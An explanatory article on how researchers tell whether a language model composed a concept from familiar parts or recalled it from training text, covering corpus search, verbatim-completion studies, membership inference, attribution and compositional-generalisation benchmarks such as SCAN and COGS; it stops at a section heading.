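# Detecting composed concepts in language models that lack observed training instances

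## What is a composed concept without observed instances?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. A composed concept is one the model builds from other concepts it learned separately. Understanding the phrase "homemade cat", for example, requires a composed concept. Most readers have never seen the phrase, but they know what "homemade" and "cat" mean, so they can work out that a homemade cat is probably a toy that somebody sewed or knitted, and that it doesn't need food.

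Language models can do something similar, though unevenly. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) compared how humans and several models judged whether a homemade cat is still a cat. The human answers spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", while all but one of the models leaned heavily towards "definitely yes". Yet when one of those models, Llama 3 70B Instruct, was asked to write short stories about a homemade cat, it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats. Given one of its stories, in which a boy and his mother make the cat out of old T-shirts, the model rated the result as probably not a cat.

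A researcher cannot tell from these answers alone whether the model combined concepts or recalled examples. The web has plenty of sewing patterns for toy cats, and a model trained on them could describe a homemade cat without combining anything. To show that a model composed a concept, a researcher has to establish both that the training text contained no instances of it and that the model's answers rely on its knowledge of the parts.

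### Concepts inside a model

A concept here is an internal state that a model uses to sort cases and make inferences. A model with the concept of a horse responds similarly to descriptions of ponies and racehorses, responds differently to descriptions of cows, and can infer "it eats grass" from "it is a horse". This definition follows the roles that philosophers and psychologists usually give concepts. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) lists inference, learning and categorisation among the capacities that depend on them.

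*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sets out stricter conditions and illustrates them with an experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton's team found an internal state that became active for many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and even for pictures of it. The state was most active only when the bridge was present, which ruled out a general "bridge" or "landmark" state. The team then forced the state to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. This test matters because a state can correlate with a topic without affecting what the model writes.

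A concept can exist in a model temporarily. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) studies concepts that a model forms while reading a short list of example words and can then use to tell which other words belong with them. The paper measures how the model's internal state for one word changes when the rest of the list is present, and provisionally takes that change to encode the concept. A concept composed from "homemade" and "cat" might likewise exist only while the model processes the phrase.

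A composed concept can still have many observed instances. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes addition as a combination of simpler concepts, such as natural numbers and counting, but any large body of text contains many worked sums. The composed concepts that are hard to detect are those whose parts are common but whose combination has no recorded instance.

### What counts as an observed instance

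An "observed instance" can mean an occurrence of the phrase in the text. Occurrences are the easiest thing to search for, but they prove little, because a text can contain a phrase without describing anything that fits it. For example, Vecchi, Marelli and colleagues opened a study of novel adjective-noun phrases with "sophisticated senator" and "legislative onion", but readers learn nothing about legislative onions from the paper.

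It can also mean that a passage described a case in other words. A customs report on imitation designer scarves describes counterfeit scarves even if it never uses that phrase, and a description can be enough to lead a model to the concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the word. The model produced the exact word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5% with 24. Its answers also depended on the word order of the description, so it was doing more than matching keywords. However, the target words were mostly ordinary nouns that presumably appear often in the training text. The experiment shows that a model can get from a description to a familiar concept, but it doesn't show that a model can build a concept that no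 passage names.

Finally, a model trained only on text never observes an instance through the senses, as a person can. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes what such a model learns as "patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself". Models that also train on photographs come somewhat closer to sensory contact. In Stevan Harnad's example, someone who has seen horses and stripes learns what a zebra is. Whether a concept needs such contact somewhere among its parts is a question about grounding, which is whatever connects a concept to the things it is about, as opposed to other words.

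For a text-only model, an observed instance is a passage in the training data that names or describes a case, and it matters which kind a researcher has ruled out. The examples below vary both whether a case is named and whether it is described. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) report in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* that "counterfeit scarf" never appears in a large corpus. The entries on what other texts describe are presumptions.

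| | Some passage describes a case | No passage describes a case |
|---|---|---|
| **The phrase occurs** | "Counterfeit watch": news reports use the phrase and describe the watches | "Legislative onion": linguists print the phrase as an example, and nobody describes the onion |
| **The phrase does not occur** | "Counterfeit scarf": reports on imitation designer scarves describe the thing under other names | "A lighthouse knitted from counterfeit scarves": a fresh coinage for something nobody has reported |

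A reader can still infer that the knitted lighthouse would sag in the rain, burn easily and be unreliable for ships. Much of the published evidence on new phrases concerns easier material. For example, Ross and colleagues also give "fake reef" as missing from the corpus, but people have often written about sinking old ships to make artificial reefs.

Researchers can rarely fill in such a table with certainty. If they search a corpus and don't find a phrase or description, it is unattested there, but the model's training text may still have contained it. Developers often don't release their training corpus, the text on which they trained the model. Ross and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the undisclosed corpora of the models they tested. An entry can also go out of date because papers that discuss a phrase's absence contain the phrase, as has happened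 with "counterfeit scarf".

This distinction helps in assessing the claim in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) that a model "likely cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data", which seems to rule out composed concepts. Few would object if "absent" means that the parts are missing as well as the whole. If only the phrase is missing, the claim is too strong, because a model can learn about imitation scarves under other names. The dispute is over concepts whose parts are all familiar but whose instances are not named or described in any passage.

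### Composing, recalling, imitating and inventing

Suppose a model correctly answers that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. It may have recalled the answer from a passage about fake designer scarves. It may have imitated a similar phrase, reasoning that a counterfeit watch is still a watch and that scarves, like watches, are accessories. Or it may have composed the answer from what "counterfeit" means and what scarves are for, since a false label doesn't make a scarf less wearable.

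All these routes give the same answer for the scarf, so that example cannot distinguish between them. "Homemade money" distinguishes between two of them. Homemade cookies are cookies, so imitation would suggest that homemade money is money, but anyone who thinks about what makes something money will notice that the issuer matters. Ross (2025) notes in *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* that linguists have often treated the understanding of completely novel phrases as an argument for composition. That argument also needs cases like homemade money, where imitation and composition give different answers, and experiments on adjective-noun pairs look for such cases.

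Concepts can be composed in more than one way. In linguistics, compositionality is the principle that the meanings of the parts, and the way grammar combines them, determine the meaning of the whole. The simplest combination is an intersection, as in "yellow flower", which applies to a thing if and only if it is yellow and a flower. "Fake" works differently, because intersecting any set of fake things with the dollar bills would leave out most fake dollar bills, which are not dollar bills. To interpret "fake N", a reader has to know which properties of an N the adjective cancels and which it keeps. A model could therefore handle "yellow flower" by composition and still fail on "fake crowd".

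A model invents details when it goes beyond what it can infer from a concept's parts. If it meets a made-up name such as "the Treaty of Orvenbach", it can infer from the word "treaty" that the agreement bound its signatories, but if it also supplies a date and a list of clauses, it has invented them. The same limit applies to a soundly composed concept such as "counterfeit scarf". One can infer from the phrase that the thing keeps a neck warm, but not how many counterfeit scarves customs officers seized last year, which is a fact about the world.

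One model can use all of these routes. Beckmann and Queloz review evidence that models reproduce some training passages word for word, rely on n-gram statistics (counts of runs of n consecutive words), and form more general internal structures. They conclude that it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task than to classify language models as a whole. A verdict of "composed" therefore applies only to a particular model answering a particular question, and does not extend to other phrases.

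### How a language model learns

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model takes a run of tokens w₁, …, wᵢ and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training usually measures the error as −log p(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ), where wᵢ₊₁ is the token that actually comes next. The error is small when the model gave that token a high probability. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error on that passage, and repeats this over the whole corpus.

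The training text doesn't label concepts or mark passages as reports, jokes or fiction. The model's parameters also don't include a list of the passages that shaped them. With such a list, detection would be easy, because anyone could look up whether an answer about counterfeit scarves rested on a customs report.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, a stack of layers through which every token passes. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention draws in information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. The activation for "cat" after "homemade" differs from the activation for "cat" after "stray". If a model combines "homemade" and "cat" into one concept, that concept should show up in the activations.

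### Probes, sparse autoencoders and out-of-distribution tests

Millière divides research on models into behavioural studies, which examine answers, probing studies, which try to decode information from activations, and interventional studies, which change activations and measure the effect on the output. The standard decoding tool is a linear probe. To test whether a model registers that an object is counterfeit, a researcher runs passages about genuine and counterfeit objects through the model and records the activation h at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a vector of weights v and a constant b so that v·h + b is positive for the counterfeit cases and negative for the genuine ones. If the probe also correctly classifies passages it was not fitted on, the activations carry information about the distinction.

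That result is a correlation, and it can mislead. The model may contain the information without using it, or the probe may have learned the distinction itself from incidental cues in the labelled passages. Millière describes how Hewitt and Liang controlled for the second problem. They also fitted probes to shuffled labels, and trusted a probe only to the extent that it did much better on the real labels.

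A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction and each a is a strength of zero or more. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. Researchers name a latent by reading the passages where its strength is highest. Templeton's team found the Golden Gate Bridge state this way, among millions of others.

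The dictionary has to be large because of superposition, in which a model encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts' directions therefore overlap, and a single number in the vector seldom represents a single concept. SAEs are meant to separate these directions, but they do so imperfectly. Feldhus and Kopf cite negative results by Smith and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than plain linear probes. The names given to latents are also interpretations. A latent that responds to every counterfeit object in a researcher's sample may really track luxury brands.

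An out-of-distribution test is one way to catch such mistakes. In ordinary testing, the researcher holds back random examples, which resemble the ones used for fitting. In an out-of-distribution test, the held-back examples differ from the fitting examples in a known way. For example, the researcher might fit the probe on counterfeit watches, purses and coins, then test it on scarves. A probe that had only learned to recognise talk of watches would fail. The same design can test a whole model. If the training data contains every part but lacks certain combinations, handling those combinations correctly is compositional generalisation. The test's value depends on those combinations being absent from the training data, which is far easier to guarantee for a small artificial language than for text from the web.

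### Why detection matters

When someone asks a language model about taking two medicines together, the answer may be based on trials of the pair, or the model may have combined separate information about each medicine from its training data. Both kinds of answer can be equally fluent. The difference matters most when a combination has effects that neither part has alone, as some drug interactions do. A patient or doctor who knew that the model had combined separate information would have a reason to look for a trial before acting on the answer. Invented names carry a related risk, since a model may or may not detect that what they refer to was absent from its training data.

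Developers have the opposite worry. A company might remove a dangerous subject, such as a method for making a toxin, from the training data, hoping to keep its model from producing it. If the model can rebuild the method from the general chemistry that remains, searching the corpus and finding no trace of the method doesn't show that the model is safe. If the model instead learned the method from a few passages that the filter missed, a better filter would solve the problem. The output looks the same in both cases, but the company needs to know which one it faces to choose a remedy.

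## How can anyone show that the training data held no instance?

No search can prove that a model's training data contains no mention of counterfeit scarves. The strength of the evidence from a negative result depends on how common the words are, how many wordings the researcher tried, and whether the corpus is the model's actual training text or a stand-in for it.

### Searching for a phrase

A program that read a whole corpus for every query would be far too slow, so researchers build an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that counts phrases of any length in trillions of tokens. Its index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that begins there. For a corpus of seven words, "the fake watch and the fake scarf", the sorted list is:

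1. and the fake scarf
2. fake scarf
3. fake watch and the fake scarf
4. scarf
5. the fake scarf
6. the fake watch and the fake scarf
7. watch and the fake scarf

The entries that begin with "fake" are now together, at 2 and 3. To count a phrase, the engine finds the first and last entries that begin with it. "Fake scarf" has one entry. "Fake coat" would fall between entries 1 and 2, but there is no entry there, so its count is zero. To find them, the engine can start in the middle of the list, check which half would contain the phrase, and repeat with that half. About 40 halvings are enough for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (author's arithmetic). The team built an index for a corpus that size in about two days on one large machine, and each count then took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

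The engine matches only exact runs of tokens. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the manual for its public search service, a query for "a" counts the word "a" and ignores the letter inside other words. A search for "counterfeit scarf" misses "counterfeit scarves", "Counterfeit Scarf" in a headline and "counterfeit-scarf" with a hyphen. The researcher has to list the variants, count each one and add up the results. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of token boundaries by indexing the raw bytes of the text, but a difference in capitalization or hyphenation still prevents a match.

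A researcher can also run a looser query for the two ideas near each other, such as "counterfeit", "fake" or "replica" close to "scarf" or "scarves". The public service allows up to 100 tokens between the words by default. But when a word has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines only a random sample of the documents that contain it. The manual gives "birds AND oil" as a query that could return zero just because of this sampling, even though plenty has been written about birds and oil. A zero from a looser query is therefore less reliable than a zero from a plain phrase search, unless the researcher raises the 50,000-match limit.

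The search also has to cover every stage of training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which the Allen Institute for AI developed and whose data it publishes in full. Nearly all of the 4.6 trillion tokens come from the first stage, but 34 billion come from a second stage and 1.6 billion from the final one, which turns the model into an assistant. A researcher who searched only the first stage could miss an exercise about counterfeit scarves in the last. If every spelling of the phrase returns zero matches in every stage, the phrase does not appear in the published corpus, which is the most an exact search can establish.

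### When zero matches are surprising

A pair of words can be missing from a corpus simply because both words are rare. Suppose a corpus holds N tokens, and two words make up fractions p and q of them. If the order of words were random, the first word would appear directly before the second about N × p × q times. In a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, two words that each make up one token in 100,000 would appear side by side in a given order about 230 times. The table gives the same calculation for rarer words, and for C4, the web collection of about 198 billion tokens in which Ross and colleagues looked for "counterfeit scarf" (all figures are the author's calculations).

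| Frequency of each word | Occurrences of each word in 2.3 trillion tokens | Expected meetings in 2.3 trillion tokens | Expected meetings in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 23 million | 230 | 20 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 230,000 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

If two words would occur together m times on average by chance, the probability that they never do is about e⁻ᵐ. For the words in the top row, that probability is almost zero, so if a search still finds no match, the cause is something other than chance. Grammar may forbid the pair, or the combination may make so little sense that nobody has had a use for it. For the words in the bottom row, the probability is about 98%, so we can't infer from a lack of matches whether the phrase is odd.

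Word frequency matters when choosing test phrases. A model trained on 230,000 occurrences of each word has had ample opportunity to learn what both mean, even though the pair is probably missing from the data. If the model fails on that pair, the novelty of the combination is a plausible cause. A missing pair of common words may simply be nonsense, which could also explain a failure.

Words in real text are not arranged at random. Adjectives tend to precede nouns, and "counterfeit" appears in articles about designer goods, where scarves also appear, so a sensible phrase will usually occur more often than the formula predicts. The middle row also shows the danger of relying on a small corpus. Such a pair would be missing from C4 by chance about four times in five, but from the larger corpus only about one time in ten.

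Natural-sounding phrases are seldom missing from a large corpus. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) studied why language models, like people, prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box". They took 9,396 phrases with two adjectives from a collection of English text and looked up each pair of adjectives in The Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models. Only 39 pairs, or 0.4%, were missing. Random pairs of adjectives would be missing more often, because these phrases came from real sentences. But researchers also tend to pick natural-sounding test phrases, which are probably closer to these phrases than to random pairs.

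Since 39 pairs were too few to test, the team turned to copies of the same models that Pythia's developers had saved throughout training. The order of the training text is public, so the team could work out which pairs each copy had already been trained on. For pairs that had not yet appeared in either order, the copies preferred the order in the original sentence up to about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This method yields many unseen phrases, and the training record establishes that they were unseen, which a search of a stand-in corpus cannot do. But the result doesn't show how the copies chose, since one trained on many instances of "big black" could have reused that order for "large black".

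A phrase that is unattested today may also appear in later text. In *Learning to Predict Novel Noun-Noun Compounds* (2019), Dhar and van der Plas trained a small neural network on pairs of nouns from books of the 1800s to the 1980s and used the 1990s to tune it. They tested it on an equal mix of real compounds that first appeared in the 2000s, such as "pitch accent", and corrupted ones, such as "pitch minister". The network sorted 84.69% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so it could often tell which unseen combinations people would go on to use. The abstract describes this result as around 85% of the generated compounds being attested in the later text, but in the test reported in the results section, the network sorted pairs it was given and didn't produce its own list of new compounds.

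The same study shows how a count of zero can mislead. Human judges rated 250 compounds that the network had accepted but the researchers had not found in the test decade. The judges gave "funeral fish" 0 out of 4 and "art direction" 3.34. Art direction was a familiar line of work long before 2000. The researchers had skipped compounds that stood next to other nouns and required at least three occurrences, so their procedure presumably missed the phrase. Dhar and van der Plas estimate that about 5% of their test items were plausible though unattested.

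### Checking what a model writes

Researchers can also start from the model's output and check how much of it appears in the training text. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced RAVEN, an early set of such measurements. They gave each model 1,000 openings from real documents, let it continue each one for about 1,000 words, and checked every n-gram in the continuation. An n-gram counted as novel only if it appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same document. Because people also repeat common phrases, they ran the same check on the human-written continuations.

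In text generated by models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were novel, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, 17% to 22% were novel, compared with 31% in the human text. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text, so the models mostly joined short familiar runs into long unfamiliar ones. But GPT-2, the largest model in the study, sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words.

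GPT-2 builds words from smaller pieces, so it could also produce words absent from its training text, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified". By the team's manual count, 96% of the new words were well formed and 94% fitted the grammar of their sentences. The new words made sense less often. In one continuation, a 4 ml tank held 10.4 ml of liquid.

A novelty check alone did not show how GPT-2 had formed a word. In one text, the model was given the unfamiliar abbreviation "LHAW" and later wrote "LHAWs". McCoy's team attributes this to composition, because the model had no similar abbreviation to copy from and must have added the plural ending to a new stem. In another text, it turned "torero", a bullfighter, into "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros", which pass the same novelty check as "LHAWs". No rule of English produces these words, so the team thinks the model identified "tore" inside "torero"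 and replaced it with other forms of "tear".

RAVEN also showed that intuition about what a corpus lacks can be wrong. Studies of child language have often assumed that children never hear mistakes such as "becomed" and "teached", and concluded that a child who says them must have applied a rule. RAVEN searched GPT-2's training text for the incorrect regular past tense of all 92 basic irregular English verbs and found every one. That corpus had 7.7 billion words, which is small by later standards.

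OLMoTrace applies the same idea to trillions of tokens. It finds every run of tokens in a model's answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. It keeps the runs made of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and sorts the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. It also found a step of a competition maths solution, word for word, in the data for the final stage of training.

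A researcher could run the tool on a model's answer about counterfeit scarves and see whether its sentences match text in a customs report. But the best match is often only loosely related to the answer. An automatic judge gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also caution against treating a match as the cause of an answer, since a model can produce a common phrase without learning it from any particular page. Nor does a lack of long matches show that the answer is a composition, since the model might be paraphrasing a customs report.

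### Completing text that the corpus does not contain

An exact search needs a rule for when a text counts as present, and most rules compare n-grams. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines a text x as a member of a dataset D if x shares at least one n-gram with any text in D. A larger n makes the rule stricter. Any shared run of five tokens is enough when n is 5, but only a complete copy counts when n equals the length of x.

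The team then tested whether a model can complete a text that is not a member of its training set. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced 151,598 sequences this way. The team deleted these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

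When they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences word for word. When they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models still completed about 1%. The researchers took a random sample of the sequences the models could still complete and searched for near-duplicates. For each one, they found a passage that differed by fewer than 20 edits and that the filter had missed. After the strictest filtering, many of the sequences the models still completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which the model had created the text in any richer sense than continuing such a pattern.

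Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while retraining OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, though it had seen none of them verbatim in training. The corpus, the sequences and the length of training all differed from the original study, so the higher figure doesn't mean the effect has grown. To save money, they ran ten experiments in one training run. The experiments could have interfered with one another, but their checks found little sign of that.

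Given these results, failing to find a model's sentence in the corpus is weak evidence that the model composed it. Suppose a model writes "Customs officers seized 300 counterfeit scarves at the port", and the corpus contains the same sentence with "200" in place of "300". A search for the full sentence would find nothing, even though the model would have composed almost none of it.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues built training sets to defeat the n-gram rule. They picked three recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have read, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. After brief extra training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could recite the original text. Randomly switching letters between upper and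 lower case also worked, because it changes the tokens but leaves the words readable. Cutting a text into short chunks mostly failed. Larger models generally succeeded more often.

The damaged copies shared no long string with the original, but nobody could have made them without it. The team says the n-gram rule is flawed because it compares strings and ignores the information that went into the dataset. The same problem applies to composed concepts. If people who knew about counterfeit scarves wrote the training text, traces of that knowledge can be spread over many passages, none of which contains the phrase. A clean case of composition would need texts about counterfeits and texts about scarves whose writers had not thought of combining the two.

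### Near-duplicates, paraphrases and translations

Near-duplicates are the easiest of these to catch, since a search for short runs will usually find some overlap, but a few changed words can still hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with another tracing method on computer code whose variables had been renamed, a change that doesn't affect what a program does. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than the other method on a measure that rewards listing the true source near the top. Each new name broke the matching run, and the fragments between the names occurred in many unrelated programs.

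An exact search likewise misses paraphrases, such as the customs report on imitation designer scarves. Researchers can search for synonyms and use the looser queries described above, but they then have to read the results, because most passages that mention a fake and a scarf are not about fake scarves. Some descriptions will still be missed because they contain no word that a researcher would think to search for, such as a novel that mentions that the designer's name on a man's silk was missing a letter.

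An English search would miss a French report on "écharpes contrefaites" (counterfeit scarves), but a model that had read the report might still use it in an English answer. The Golden Gate Bridge state in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to several languages, so what a model learns in one language can be available in another. A careful search therefore repeats the main queries in each major language of the corpus. Publishing the full list of queries also lets readers try wordings that are missing from it.

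### Tracing an answer to the passages that shaped it

Training-data attribution is a way to find which passages affected the answer without guessing how they were worded. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without a passage and see whether the answer changed, but doing this for billions of passages would take too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from a single trained model. They use the gradient, which gives the small change in each parameter that would reduce the model's error on a given text. If the change that reduces the error on a training passage would also make the model more likely to give its answer about scarves, the passage receives a high score.

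Scoring training passages by their influence on the answer could help find those that a search misses, since a French report or a paraphrase might score highly without sharing any words with the answer. If the highest scores all went to passages about counterfeit watches and passages about ordinary scarves, that would support composition. However, Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens, which is why OLMoTrace matches words instead. Bordt and Pawelczyk are more optimistic, and cite recent work that has applied attribution methods to large language models without retraining. Both assessments can be right, because a method can work on a large model and still need too much computation to run on every passage the model read. A claim of absence has to cover every passage, and a ranking of the top thousand passages in a sample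 cannot rule out a customs report elsewhere in the training data.

Attribution also corrects a bias in the search for instances, which counts every match as disqualifying. Another of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments suggests that a few exposures may have little lasting effect. They added test questions and answers to the training data and measured how much this inflated the model's score at the end of training. Questions that appeared four times raised the score by about one percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. By the same reasoning, a single forgotten page about counterfeit scarves wouldn't prove that the model had recalled its answer, but the researcher could no longer rule out recall by pointing to the corpus.

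### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can use membership inference to try to infer from the model alone whether it trained on a given passage. In a simple version, the researcher checks whether the model assigns the passage a suspiciously high probability, because models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on.

The method has had problems with language models. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that membership can be inherently blurry for natural language because so much text overlaps with other text. They also cite Das and colleagues, who found that year that the usual tests drew members and non-members from different kinds of text. If the members are all older articles, for instance, a method can score well by detecting which articles are old.

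Membership inference works better when the developer prepares for it. Bordt and Pawelczyk added a known pattern of random noise to the model's internal representation of some training passages. They later checked whether the model's gradients on the clean passages lined up with that noise. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on unmarked passages, the test detected marked passages more often than chance throughout training, and it detected recent ones best. A developer can use this test to audit a model's training data, but must add the noise during training.

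A membership test checks whether a model trained on a passage that the researcher supplies. Even with a perfect one, the researcher would have to test every possible description of a counterfeit scarf to show that the training data contained none.

When the training corpus is secret, the usual substitute is to search public text that probably overlaps with it. The Infini-gram mini team indexed 46 terabytes of public text, including three large web crawls from early 2025, and searched for questions from 24 standard tests of language models. They split each question into overlapping 50-character strings and classed it as "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the crawls. They found noticeable contamination in 12 of the tests, affecting as much as 40% of the material in one reading test, SQuAD. Such a match is good evidence that the question could have been in the training data of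 a model trained on recent web text.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence. A phrase that appears three times on average in a corpus the size of C4 would be absent by chance about 5% of the time. Its absence from C4 therefore makes any higher frequency unlikely, but does not rule out three occurrences per 198 billion tokens. At that rate, a secret corpus of ten trillion tokens of similar text would contain about 150 occurrences (author's arithmetic). "Counterfeit scarf" could therefore be missing from C4 and still have appeared many times in the training data of the models that Ross and colleagues tested.

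Researchers can make a training instance less likely by designing the phrase instead of looking for one. Each added word multiplies the expected count by that word's frequency. Three words that each make up one token in 100,000 should occur in a given order about 0.01 times in ten trillion tokens, even though each is common enough for the model to have learned it well (author's arithmetic). Related words tend to appear together, so the phrase should combine subjects that rarely share a page, as the lighthouse knitted from counterfeit scarves does. However, such phrases resemble riddles more than the questions people usually ask a model. Researchers can also ask about things that first appeared after the model's training data ends, if they know that date.

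Developers could settle many of the simpler cases without releasing their data. OLMoTrace works for any model whose developer can search the full training set, and a developer could use the same kind of index to report how often a phrase occurs. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's count, and they would still need to think of the right phrases to ask about.

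## When do neural networks handle new combinations of known parts?

Researchers who write the training data themselves know exactly what is missing from it. In a controlled split, they train a network on some combinations of a set of parts and test it on the rest, making sure that every part appears in training. An observed instance here is any training example that contains the combination. The languages are usually small enough that a short program can also check for other wordings of the combination.

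### Withholding "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a language with a vocabulary of 13 words. It has 20,910 navigation commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping.

A network must answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP, which would be easy for a person who knew what "jump" and "walk twice" meant. In the hardest split, the training set contains "jump" on its own, with the answer JUMP, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and thousands of longer commands such as "walk opposite left and run twice". The researchers withhold every command that combines "jump" with another word, including "jump twice", "jump left" and "jump and jump", whose answer is also JUMP JUMP.

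Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual design for machine translation. When they withheld a random fifth of the commands from training, the best network got 99.8% of the withheld commands right. One network scored about 93% after training on 4% of the commands. But a random split leaves large pieces of the test commands in the training set. For instance, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was not in the training set, but each half appeared there 83 times in other commands.

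The networks did much worse when the training and test data were split systematically. The best network scored 20.8% when it trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and had to produce sequences of 24 to 48. The same network reached 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct length, so part of the problem was stopping at the right point. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, reports that recurrent networks averaged 12.5% on the split that withholds combinations with "jump" from training.

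*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links this failure to the vector the network learns for each word. "Run" and "look" appear in similar commands, so their vectors are similar, and the network can treat a new command with "run" like an old one with "look". "Jump" appeared only alone, and its vector did not resemble the others. The network had been relying on similarities between commands, which was enough for the random split.

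A good SCAN score can also be misleading. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, reversed the task, so networks had to produce the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

### From commands to English sentences

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to natural language. A grammar generates English sentences, and the network must translate each one into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. The 24,155 training examples have deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject, but the test includes it as the object in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each.

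Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but averaged only 16% to 35% on the gaps. Scores on the gaps had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in random starting values and example order. A single trained network is therefore weak evidence about what its design can do.

Most of the 21 gaps require putting a familiar word into a familiar sentence pattern. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes such cases as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" follow only objects in training but follow subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two require deeper nesting of phrases than any training sentence contains. Kim and Linzen found the structural cases harder.

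Some of the failures are due to the notation. COGS formulas label each person or thing by the position of its word in the sentence, so a network can represent who did what correctly and still be marked wrong for an incorrect position number. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the notation that strongly affect scores, and questions whether the benchmark measures how well networks interpret meaning.

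More recent models do better on COGS. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports that two general-purpose language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 81% to 84% on COGS after extra training on these benchmarks. A model that failed every structural case in the original set of gaps could still score 86% (author's arithmetic), so that average could hide a serious weakness. On SCAN's longer sequences, the two models scored between 12% and 23%, about the same as the best recurrent network in 2017. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

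Using a pretrained model also removes the split's guarantee that the test combinations were absent from training, because researchers control only the data used in the extra training. The web is full of sentences in which somebody likes, feeds or rescues a hedgehog, and SCAN's commands and answers have been online for years.

### Five tests instead of one

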